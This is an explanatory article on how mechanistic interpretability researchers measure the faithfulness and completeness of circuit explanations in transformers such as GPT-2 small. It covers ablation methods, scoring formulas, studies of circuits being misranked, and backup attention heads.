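# Measuring the quality of circuit explanations: completeness, minimality and generalisability

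## Circuits, ablation and what has to be measured

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal calculations. They commonly produce circuit explanations. A circuit explanation is a claim that a small part of the network produces one particular behaviour, usually with an account of the algorithm that part runs. The behaviours are often simple, such as completing a sentence with the right name, or continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Researchers have no agreed way to grade these explanations. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe circuit metrics as largely unstandardised and note that researchers often define even the most common one ad hoc.

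### A transformer as a graph

Most recent circuit research studies transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. A fixed function, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities.

As the model processes its input, it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

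Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions. It gives weights to the current and earlier tokens ("attending" to those with high weights) and adds a mixture of what the stream holds at those positions to the current position. An MLP works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many circuit studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

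To draw this as a computational graph, researchers make each head and each MLP a node, and draw an edge wherever one component's output forms part of another's input. Because the stream is a sum, the output of a head in layer 2 reaches layer 11 as directly as it reaches layer 3, so each component has edges to all components in later layers. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine where it attends, and the value determines what it copies. Each source has a separate edge to each input, so a single head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 432 incoming edges, three from each of 144 sources (the embedding, 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLPs). The whole model has about 32,000 edges (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

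A researcher can also graph the same model with every neuron as a node, or with a separate node for each head at each token position. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that single heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so these components may not match the natural divisions of the computation. Some studies instead use the features of a sparse autoencoder as nodes. A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary that approximates the model's activations as a sum of a few features.

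### What replaces the missing parts

A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph that, according to the explanation, is responsible for one behaviour. Everything else in the model is its complement. The obvious test is to run the circuit alone and compare its output with the model's, but a circuit doesn't run alone. Later components add up whatever reaches them, and something has to stand where the complement's outputs used to be. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, therefore define the circuit's output C(x) through the full model M:

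C(x) = M(x), computed with every output a from outside C replaced by a substitute ã.

This replacement is ablation. The subgraph does not settle what ã should be, and C(x) has no value until somebody chooses.

An invented example shows how much a circuit's measured output can depend on what replaces the parts left out. Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of two heads, subtracts 5, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The circuit contains the neuron and the first head, which outputs 2 on this input. The circuit omits the second head, which outputs 6 on this input and, across a set of reference inputs, outputs 2 half the time and 6 the other half. In the full model the neuron outputs 2 + 6 − 5 = 3. If the omitted head's output is replaced with zero, the neuron outputs 0. If it is replaced with the head's average over the reference inputs, 4, the neuron outputs 1. If it is replaced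 with the head's output on a randomly drawn reference input, the neuron outputs 0 or 3, which averages 1.5.

Zero ablation, the simplest rule, sets the missing outputs to zero. But zero has no special meaning to a network, and later components may depend on a missing part's usual output as a kind of constant, as the neuron above does. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation on GPT-2 small and found the results noisy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses it for its main experiments, but calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats the experiments with averages as a check.

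Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some reference set. Wang and colleagues used it to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Their reference sentences follow the same templates but contain three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. Averaging over these sentences keeps the information that there is a name at a given position but removes which name it is. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would also have kept the information that a name repeats, which is true of every IOI sentence and helps to solve the task. Mean ablation can also substitute a value that the component never produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with outputs that lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre.

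Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the value it took on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves one component's output, and inserts it during a run on the Colosseum prompt. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Components that register only that the text is English, or that it states a location, have no effect, because both prompts share those features. If the second prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would identify the components that carry the language. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this method probably the most principled, because the network really produces every inserted value. The drawback is that the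 result depends on the second prompt, which, as Mueller and colleagues observe, largely defines the task.

A component's output can also be replaced with random noise, or with a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's predictions. Node ablation replaces the output for every later component, while edge ablation replaces it for only one. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Ablating the embedding of "Peace" as a node breaks the behaviour, but doesn't show whether the head, the neuron or both depend on that word. Ablating the edge from "Peace" to the head does no harm, while ablating the edge from "Peace" to the neuron breaks the behaviour, which shows that only the neuron depends on it.

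Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices: how fine-grained the graph is, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to substitute, which token positions to ablate, whether to ablate the circuit or its complement, and whether to start from a normal run and destroy information or start from a run on an altered prompt and restore it. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that agreed on all six.

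### The IOI circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the IOI task has become the standard test case for measures of quality. They built their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Working backwards from the output, they looked for heads whose replacement changed the answer, then for heads that influenced those heads. They found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads this way, in seven classes. They claim that these heads carry out a three-step algorithm: find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

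| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, through the information at "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", collect the signal and turn the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
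| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over much of the name movers' work when those are ablated |

The last two classes are hard to fit into any simple notion of a circuit. The negative heads work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that they make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. The team found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers to check whether they had missed any others. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They kept eight of these, using a cut-off that they call arbitrary. Four closely resemble name movers, while one attends to the second "John" and works against the right answer. The definition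 of a circuit does not settle whether a head belongs to it if the head contributes little until something else breaks.

The explanation also does not cover the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left them running throughout, so the complement in their tests contains only the other attention heads. In their early trials, ablating any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

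### Comparing two outputs

Once an ablation rule has given the circuit an output, a researcher needs a number that says how far it lies from the model's. Wang and colleagues use the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference between the right and wrong names averages 3.56, and the model ranks the right name higher 99.3% of the time. Under softmax, a difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). With the other heads mean-ablated, the circuit retains 87% of the average difference.

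Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference because transformer components add to the residual stream, and each addition changes the difference by an amount that depends little on the other components. The same addition might change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that merely predicts that some name comes next. However, it doesn't distinguish a rise in the right name's logit from a fall in the wrong name's, since both increase the difference.

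Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, takes in the whole output. If the model gives each possible next token t the probability P(t), and the circuit gives it Q(t), then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)],

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The unit is the bit for logarithms to base 2 and the nat for natural logarithms. Conmy and colleagues score subgraphs in this way, averaging the divergence between model and subgraph over a set of prompts.

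Logit difference and KL divergence can give different results for the same circuit. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "John" 0.1 and "the" 0.3, while the circuit gives them 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. "Mary" is six times as likely as "John" in both, so the logit difference is identical. The KL divergence is 0.25 nats, because the circuit has moved probability from the names to "the". This is a real error if the circuit is supposed to explain everything the model does at that point in the sentence, but it is irrelevant if the circuit is only supposed to explain the choice between the two names.

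### Where a computation happens, and what it is

An explanation needs more than a list of 26 heads. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two parts, where in the network the computation takes place and what algorithm it follows. In the paper's example of a vision model that recognises rectangles, the "where" is a set of modules and their connections. The "what" is that some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last one checks for four right angles. A mapping connects the two parts by specifying what pattern of activity in a module counts as "right angle present". The paper calls the mapping consistent if running a step in the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then running the corresponding step of the algorithm.

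Ablating the complement tests the "where" but gives little evidence about the "what". For example, Wang and colleagues describe the solution to the IOI task in two ways. One is the three-step rule, which removes duplicated names, and the other is to choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. The two rules give the same answer on every sentence from the 15 templates, and the same heads would pass or fail the same ablation test whichever rule one attached to them. The rules give different results on a passage that Wang and colleagues made by inserting "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names now occur twice, so the three-step rule leaves no name to output, while the other rule still gives "Mary".

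The quality of a circuit explanation therefore has to be measured in several ways. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the model when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness isn't enough, because the entire model is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself and explains nothing. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing it could do without. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses, so a circuit that stopped at the name movers would be incomplete because it would leave out the backup heads. An explanation generalises if it still holds for new sentences, new samples or another model. All four criteria apply to the subgraph, and the stated algorithm needs a separate test.

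The answers matter because people want to use these explanations. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internals to change their behaviour, and predicting what they will do in untested situations. A monitor based on an incomplete circuit can miss the behaviour when components outside the circuit produce it. Disabling a circuit with many unnecessary components may damage unrelated abilities. A prediction about a new situation is only as reliable as the evidence that the explanation extends to it, and tests on 15 sentence templates may not provide that evidence.

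## Faithfulness: how closely a circuit reproduces the model

Faithfulness is the most common test of a circuit. Researchers usually report it as a difference, a ratio or a KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model. The same circuit can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

### Differences, ratios and divergences

Wang and colleagues compare two averages. F(M) is the full model's logit difference averaged over the IOI sentences, and F(C) is the circuit's. Their measure of faithfulness is the gap

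|F(M) − F(C)|,

which is zero when the two averages agree. For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's average of 3.56, which is where the figure of 87% comes from.

Wang and colleagues average the logit differences before subtracting, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 1 and 4. The gap between the averages is zero, although the circuit is wrong by 3 on both prompts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) instead averages the per-prompt distances, or their squares, which gives 3 or 9 here.

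A gap of 0.46 means little to someone who doesn't know how large the model's own logit difference is, or how much of it would remain with no circuit at all. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, allow for both with a normalised ratio:

(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. Marks and colleagues use mean ablation, so their empty circuit keeps what the task's sentences have in common and loses what is specific to each one. The ratio is 0 if the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 if it matches the model.

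The baseline can change the score substantially. With the IOI circuit's averages of 3.10 and 3.56, the ratio is 87% if the empty circuit scores 0, but it would be 71% if the empty circuit scored 2. A baseline near 0 is plausible for the IOI task, since nothing would make a model favour either name without information about them. In a multiple-choice test, however, a model that tends to pick option A will get some questions right without information about them.

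Marks and colleagues applied the ratio to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using sparse autoencoder features as nodes. The circuit they interpreted in detail has 86 nodes and handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does". Their account of how the model picks the verb is readable, but the circuit's ratio is 0.21, so most of the performance above the baseline depends on parts they left out.

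The ratio has no upper or lower limit. It exceeds 1 when the rest of the model, on balance, works against the answer, as the negative name movers do in the IOI task. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons average 1.01 on a similar ratio. Whether 1.2 is better or worse than 0.9 depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want the parts that help the model do the task, in which case a higher ratio is better. Others want every part that affects the task, including the harmful ones, in which case 1 is best. Their benchmark has a separate score for each goal.

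The ratio also becomes unstable when the model's score is close to the baseline. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They scored each answer to multiple-choice questions about marketing by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. Their baseline was the model's score on an altered question that lacks the key information. Resample ablation of every component would give the same score, because every value would come from the altered question.

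| Question | Model | Baseline | Circuit | Normalised ratio | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1 the circuit is only 0.14 away from the model, but the model is only 0.12 away from the baseline, so the ratio is above 2. On question 2 the model does worse than the baseline and the circuit does worse still, which also gives a ratio above 1. The last column is the alternative that Wu and Barez propose:

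1 − min(|F(M) − F(C)| / |F(M) − F(∅)|, 1).

This score stays between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting, but it still has the small denominator. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both score 0, although their errors are 0.14 and 1.09 respectively.

KL divergence doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, and because it is never negative, errors on different prompts can't cancel. Conmy and colleagues used it to guide ACDC, an automatic search that removes an edge if this raises the divergence by less than a set threshold. The results depended on the task. ACDC recovered the published IOI circuit better with KL divergence than with logit difference, but it did well on a circuit for completing Python documentation with a score designed for that task.

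KL divergence has no upper limit, because a circuit can give almost no probability to a token that the model makes likely. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) therefore treats it as unsuitable for comparing tasks and adds a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint, and it can't exceed 1 bit. In the earlier three-token example, where the KL divergence was 0.25 nats, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.09 bits.

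### Averaging over prompts

Researchers who report a percentage also have to decide whether to average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, the circuit's are 4 and 3, and the baseline is 0. The averages are 2.5 for the model and 3.5 for the circuit, so the ratio of the means is 140%. The ratios for the individual prompts are 100% and 300%, so the mean of the ratios is 200%.

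The mean of the ratios gives great weight to prompts where the model scores the right answer only slightly above the wrong one. If the model's second logit difference were 0.01 instead of 1, the ratio of the means would be 175%, while the mean of the ratios would be 15,050%.

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the means. When Miller and colleagues recalculated the IOI score as the mean of each prompt's ratio, they got substantially higher percentages, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the ratio of the means and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses the mean of the ratios, so their percentages are not comparable.

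### Re-tests of three published circuits

Miller and colleagues also repeated the tests of three published circuits with small changes of method. The IOI circuit's scores changed most visibly when they ablated edges instead of nodes. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as heads that pass information to each other along particular edges, but they tested it by ablating heads, which keeps every connection between the remaining heads, including those outside the explanation. When Miller and colleagues ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. With the token positions also set as the explanation specifies, the median was well over 100%. This version of the test comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claim, so the 87% was measured on a larger graph than the one they describe. By contrast, Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of a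 circuit's nodes can raise its accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Other changes to the IOI test had smaller but consistent effects:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every token position, without regard to the positions in the explanation, lowered the scores.
- Sentences that begin "When John and Mary", with the giver first, scored higher than sentences that begin "When Mary and John".
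- The score rose with the number of reference sentences behind each mean. Wang and colleagues used about seven for each template.

Even with the method fixed, scores also varied between prompts, and those for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The IOI circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have the right mean and a low variance, since otherwise the researcher may have picked parts whose errors happen to cancel out across prompts. They recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

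The docstring circuit belongs to a small four-layer model without MLPs. The model reads a Python function and the beginning of its documentation, and has to predict which argument the documentation should describe next. The circuit's discoverers tested it by resample-ablating nodes at all token positions and counting how often the right argument had the highest logit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. They conclude that the discoverers would have trusted their circuit more after the mean-ablation test and less after the resample-ablation test. Keeping the circuit's components only at the positions given in the explanation lowered the score, which suggests that they contribute significantly at other positions too.

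The largest effect came from the sports-player circuit in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Given an athlete's name, the model has to predict whether the athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablate everything, the model is right about a third of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. With resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit are right 0% of the time. The replacement values come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they push the model towards a wrong answer. The circuit does far better with mean ablation. The original work aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything it needs to answer, so the 0% doesn't refute it.

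### Whether the ablation decides the task

Miller and colleagues argue from these results that a set of prompts doesn't define a task by itself, so which circuit is best for those prompts depends on the ablation. To complete an IOI sentence, GPT-2 small has to determine that a name comes next and which name it is. Zero ablation destroys both kinds of information, so the circuit has to contain the parts that produce both. Mean ablation over sentences of the same form supplies the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice between names. On this view, the two scores measure performance on different tasks.

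Niels and Iván, who worked on circuit metrics in a research training programme in 2023–24, give a simpler case, in which part of a model outputs the same non-zero value on every prompt in the task. If a researcher leaves this part out of the circuit, zero ablation removes the value and the circuit is likely to fail, whereas resample ablation replaces the value with an identical one and changes nothing. Miller and colleagues found an edge of this kind in a small model with a known program, where it carried only token positions.

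One reply is that the difficulty comes from vague questions, and that a clear question has one right ablation. On this view, someone who wants to know everything it takes to produce the behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. Someone who wants to know how the model chooses between two names, given that the next word should be a name, should use replacements that keep the form of the sentence and change the names.

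Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well the model could have done on the task without a given component. They look for the replacement that does the least damage while carrying no information about the current input. The best replacement is always a constant, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the possible constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Optimal ablation therefore uses the constant that, on average over the task's prompts, keeps the model's output closest to normal.

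Li and Janson want the least damaging replacement because ablation can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that later components need, which is the effect they want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. In the sports-player test, for example, resample ablation gave the circuit signals about the wrong athlete.

The earlier example of a neuron fed by two heads shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the head inside the circuit outputs 2 on every input. The omitted head still outputs 2 or 6 equally often, so the neuron outputs 0 or 3 in the full model.

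| Replacement for the omitted head | Neuron's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4.5 |
| Random reference value | 0 or 3 | 4.5 |
| Mean, 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Best constant, 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The differences are larger in GPT-2 small. Li and Janson ablated heads and MLPs one at a time on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. They infer that spoofing accounts for most of the damage the older methods measure.

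This supports the reply, but it doesn't really contradict Miller and colleagues. Optimal ablation is the one right answer to Li and Janson's question, but a researcher can reasonably ask a different one. The constants come from the task's prompts, so they can carry the information that a name should come next. Anyone who wants the circuit to include the parts that compute this will need another ablation. Both sides can agree that a percentage has no clear meaning until the researcher says which question it is meant to answer.

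### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and many automatic methods search for the circuit with the best score, so the score has to rank circuits correctly. Ablation could distort the ranking because it changes the inputs that the remaining components receive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal values outside their natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that unnatural values should damage a circuit much more often than they help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That seems plausible for a single circuit, but mean ablation can still rank two circuits in the wrong order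 if it damages the better one more.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. They compared pairs of circuits for the same task, both the same size so that neither could score better by keeping more of the model. They scored each circuit by its average KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, then counted how often it gave the same answer as the intact model on another 100 held-out prompts. Matching the model's mistakes counted as agreement, as it does in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). For Greater-Than, the task of completing sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", they instead counted how often the answer was greater than the last two digits of the starting year, here 17. They call a pair misranked if the circuit that does worse on the held-out prompts has the better KL score.

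In their first experiment, they took published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models (IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms) and known circuits from ten small benchmark models, rather than using a search method. They made variants of each circuit, keeping its size the same, by swapping anywhere from one component to three-quarters of them for components outside the circuit. With resample ablation, the KL score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of variants on the four pretrained-model tasks.

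The share of pairs that the score misranked sometimes depended heavily on the ablation. On Greater-Than it was 4.4% with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the held-out prompts. But no ablation was worst in every case. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its variants, the score misranked 33.9% of the pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation.

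The second experiment used circuits from four automatic methods. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of every edge from gradients, ACDC removes edges one by one, and Edge-SP learns by optimisation which edges to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times on each task with different prompts, then compared the circuits that the same method had produced. On the four pretrained-model tasks together, the KL score misranked the following shares of the pairs:

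| Method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Other formulas had similarly high error rates. With resample ablation and across all four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

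The resample column overstates the problem, because the average loss in the misranked pairs behind it was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on the held-out prompts, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 held-out prompts with three different sources of replacement values. On a task with one answer per prompt, that makes 300 answers, so a difference of one point is three answers. Many of these pairs are nearly tied, and a different sample of prompts could reverse their order. But some reversals are more serious. Among the variants in the first experiment, 333 of the 2,879 pairs that resample ablation misranked on the pretrained-model tasks involved a loss of five points or more.

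Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. The circuit's components normally work alongside the rest of the model, but after ablation they work with replacement values instead. A circuit may then score well because those values happen to disrupt it less, even if it reproduces the model less well. Taking the replacement values from real prompts doesn't avoid this, because a value that is normal in one sentence can be disruptive in another.

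To test the idea, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the KL score made the same mistake on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the original signals on some of the edges outside them, trying up to 50 combinations of edges for each pair. A repair counted only if it ranked the two circuits correctly on both the first set of prompts and the held-out set. They found a successful repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resample ablation. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of edges was enough, and these were often the ablated inputs of a single component.

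This is good evidence that the replacement values contribute to the reversals, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute, because the search had many chances to find something that worked. Geng and colleagues also note that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not have computed. They propose the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a new score.

Performance on the held-out prompts is a limited standard too, because it also depends on ablation. Geng and colleagues measured it by running each circuit alone, always with resample ablation. When the KL score also uses resample ablation, a reversal means that two measures of the same ablated circuit disagree, one based on whole distributions and the other on final answers. When the score uses zero ablation, a reversal can also mean that the circuit has to perform a different task under each ablation, as Miller and colleagues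 would expect. The 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that scores under zero ablation are poor predictors of performance under resample ablation, but it doesn't show which ablation is closer to how the model normally works. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the model's mechanism.

### What a faithfulness score establishes

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is sufficient in a limited sense. When the rest of the model is replaced in a particular way, the circuit roughly reproduces the model's output on a particular set of prompts. Most small subgraphs of a model would fail this test, so a high score supports the claim that the circuit carries much of the information the task requires. The score is weaker evidence about single prompts, unless the researcher also reports how much it varies across prompts.

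A low score is harder to interpret, because the replacement values may have caused it, as they did for the sports-player circuit. Scores for different circuits are comparable only if they use the same ablation, prompts and averaging method. Even then, the results of Geng and colleagues suggest that a slightly higher score is a weak reason to prefer one circuit to another.

A faithfulness score cannot show that a circuit contains everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues built a naive version of the IOI circuit from 13 of its 26 heads. They left out all the negative and backup name movers and some of the induction and duplicate-token heads. The naive circuit still scored better on faithfulness, with a gap from the model of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

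## Completeness: whether anything has been left out

A faithful circuit can be incomplete if the model has two ways of doing the same task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, that share no components. The model runs both and combines their results with an OR, so it succeeds if either chain does. A researcher who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit, because C₁ can do the task alone. But the model also uses C₂, so disabling C₁ would not stop the behaviour.

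### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same parts are missing from both. Let K be any set of components in the circuit C. Then C∖K is the circuit without those components, M∖K is the model without them, and F is the average logit difference, as before. The incompleteness score for K is

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|,

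and C is complete if this score is small for every subset K of C. In the OR example, let F be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Setting K = C₁ leaves the circuit empty, so F(C₁∖K) = 0. The model still has C₂, so F(M∖K) = 1. The incompleteness score is 1, the largest possible.

When K is empty, the score reduces to |F(C) − F(M)|, the faithfulness gap. A complete circuit is therefore also faithful, at least on average.

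Nobody can check every subset of a circuit of realistic size. A circuit with n components has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and about 10³⁰¹ for a circuit of 1,000 edges, an ordinary size for circuits found by automatic methods. Checking each subset requires running both the circuit and the model on enough sentences to get reliable averages.

Wang and colleagues chose subsets of the IOI circuit in three ways. They drew ten at random, took each class of heads as a subset, and built ten more with a greedy search that changed the subset one head at a time to maximise the score. The random subsets and the classes all gave low scores, but the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what they had in common.

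By the definition, the IOI circuit is not complete, but it did better than the naive 13-head circuit on the easier tests. After random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed, the model performed much better than the naive circuit. This showed that the naive circuit lacked parts the model could use when others were removed, an omission that had improved its faithfulness score. The greedy search, however, found similarly high scores for both circuits. Without results for a circuit that is known to be complete, it is hard to tell whether a score of 3.09 means that important heads are missing or is what such a search would find in any circuit much smaller than its model.

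Researchers who report completeness often use only the easier tests. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), which follows the IOI circuit through fine-tuning, tests completeness only by removing whole classes of heads, a test the original circuit also passed.

### Backup heads

The backup name movers are the IOI circuit's version of the OR example, and they help explain why ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them began to increase it. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, leads to this behaviour, but they did not establish the cause.

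Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found that the logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their normal outputs, so that the heads could not respond to the loss of the name movers, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

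It is debatable whether a complete circuit has to include backup heads. Wang's criterion requires them, because the full model can still do the task when the name movers are removed, and a circuit without backups can't. One could object that a circuit is supposed to explain the model as it normally runs, when the backup heads do little, and that a model with the three name movers removed is a different network. It would be reasonable to leave the backups out of an account of how GPT-2 small usually picks "Mary". But anyone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about them, and so does anyone who tests circuits by ablation, because the ablation itself can make the backups more active.

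Backup heads are also hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. For example, suppose a network adds up the outputs of three components. The first outputs 1, the second outputs 1 minus the first one's output, and the third always outputs 0. In the intact network, the second and third both output 0 and have the same connection to the total, and zero-ablating either one changes nothing. But if the first is removed, the second outputs 1 and the total stays at 1.

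Gong and colleagues ablate each component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of components, and rank components by how much the effect grows. In the example, the effect grows from 0 to 1 for the backup and stays at 0 for the useless component. They removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads this way. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

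They then added the eight top-ranked heads to a version of the IOI circuit without backups. Their incompleteness score uses a single subset, the three name movers, and compares how far the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the model when those heads are removed:

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backup heads | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the eight published backup heads | 0.30 |
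| With the eight heads whose effect grew most | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads whose effect was largest after the removal | 0.18 |

The heads in the last row score best but match the published backups poorly. Ablating them along with the name movers changed the model's output differently from ablating the published backups (the KL divergence between the two results was 0.46, compared with 0.17 for the heads whose effect grew most). It also disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text more. A circuit can therefore match the model's response to a removal without containing the parts that produce that response.

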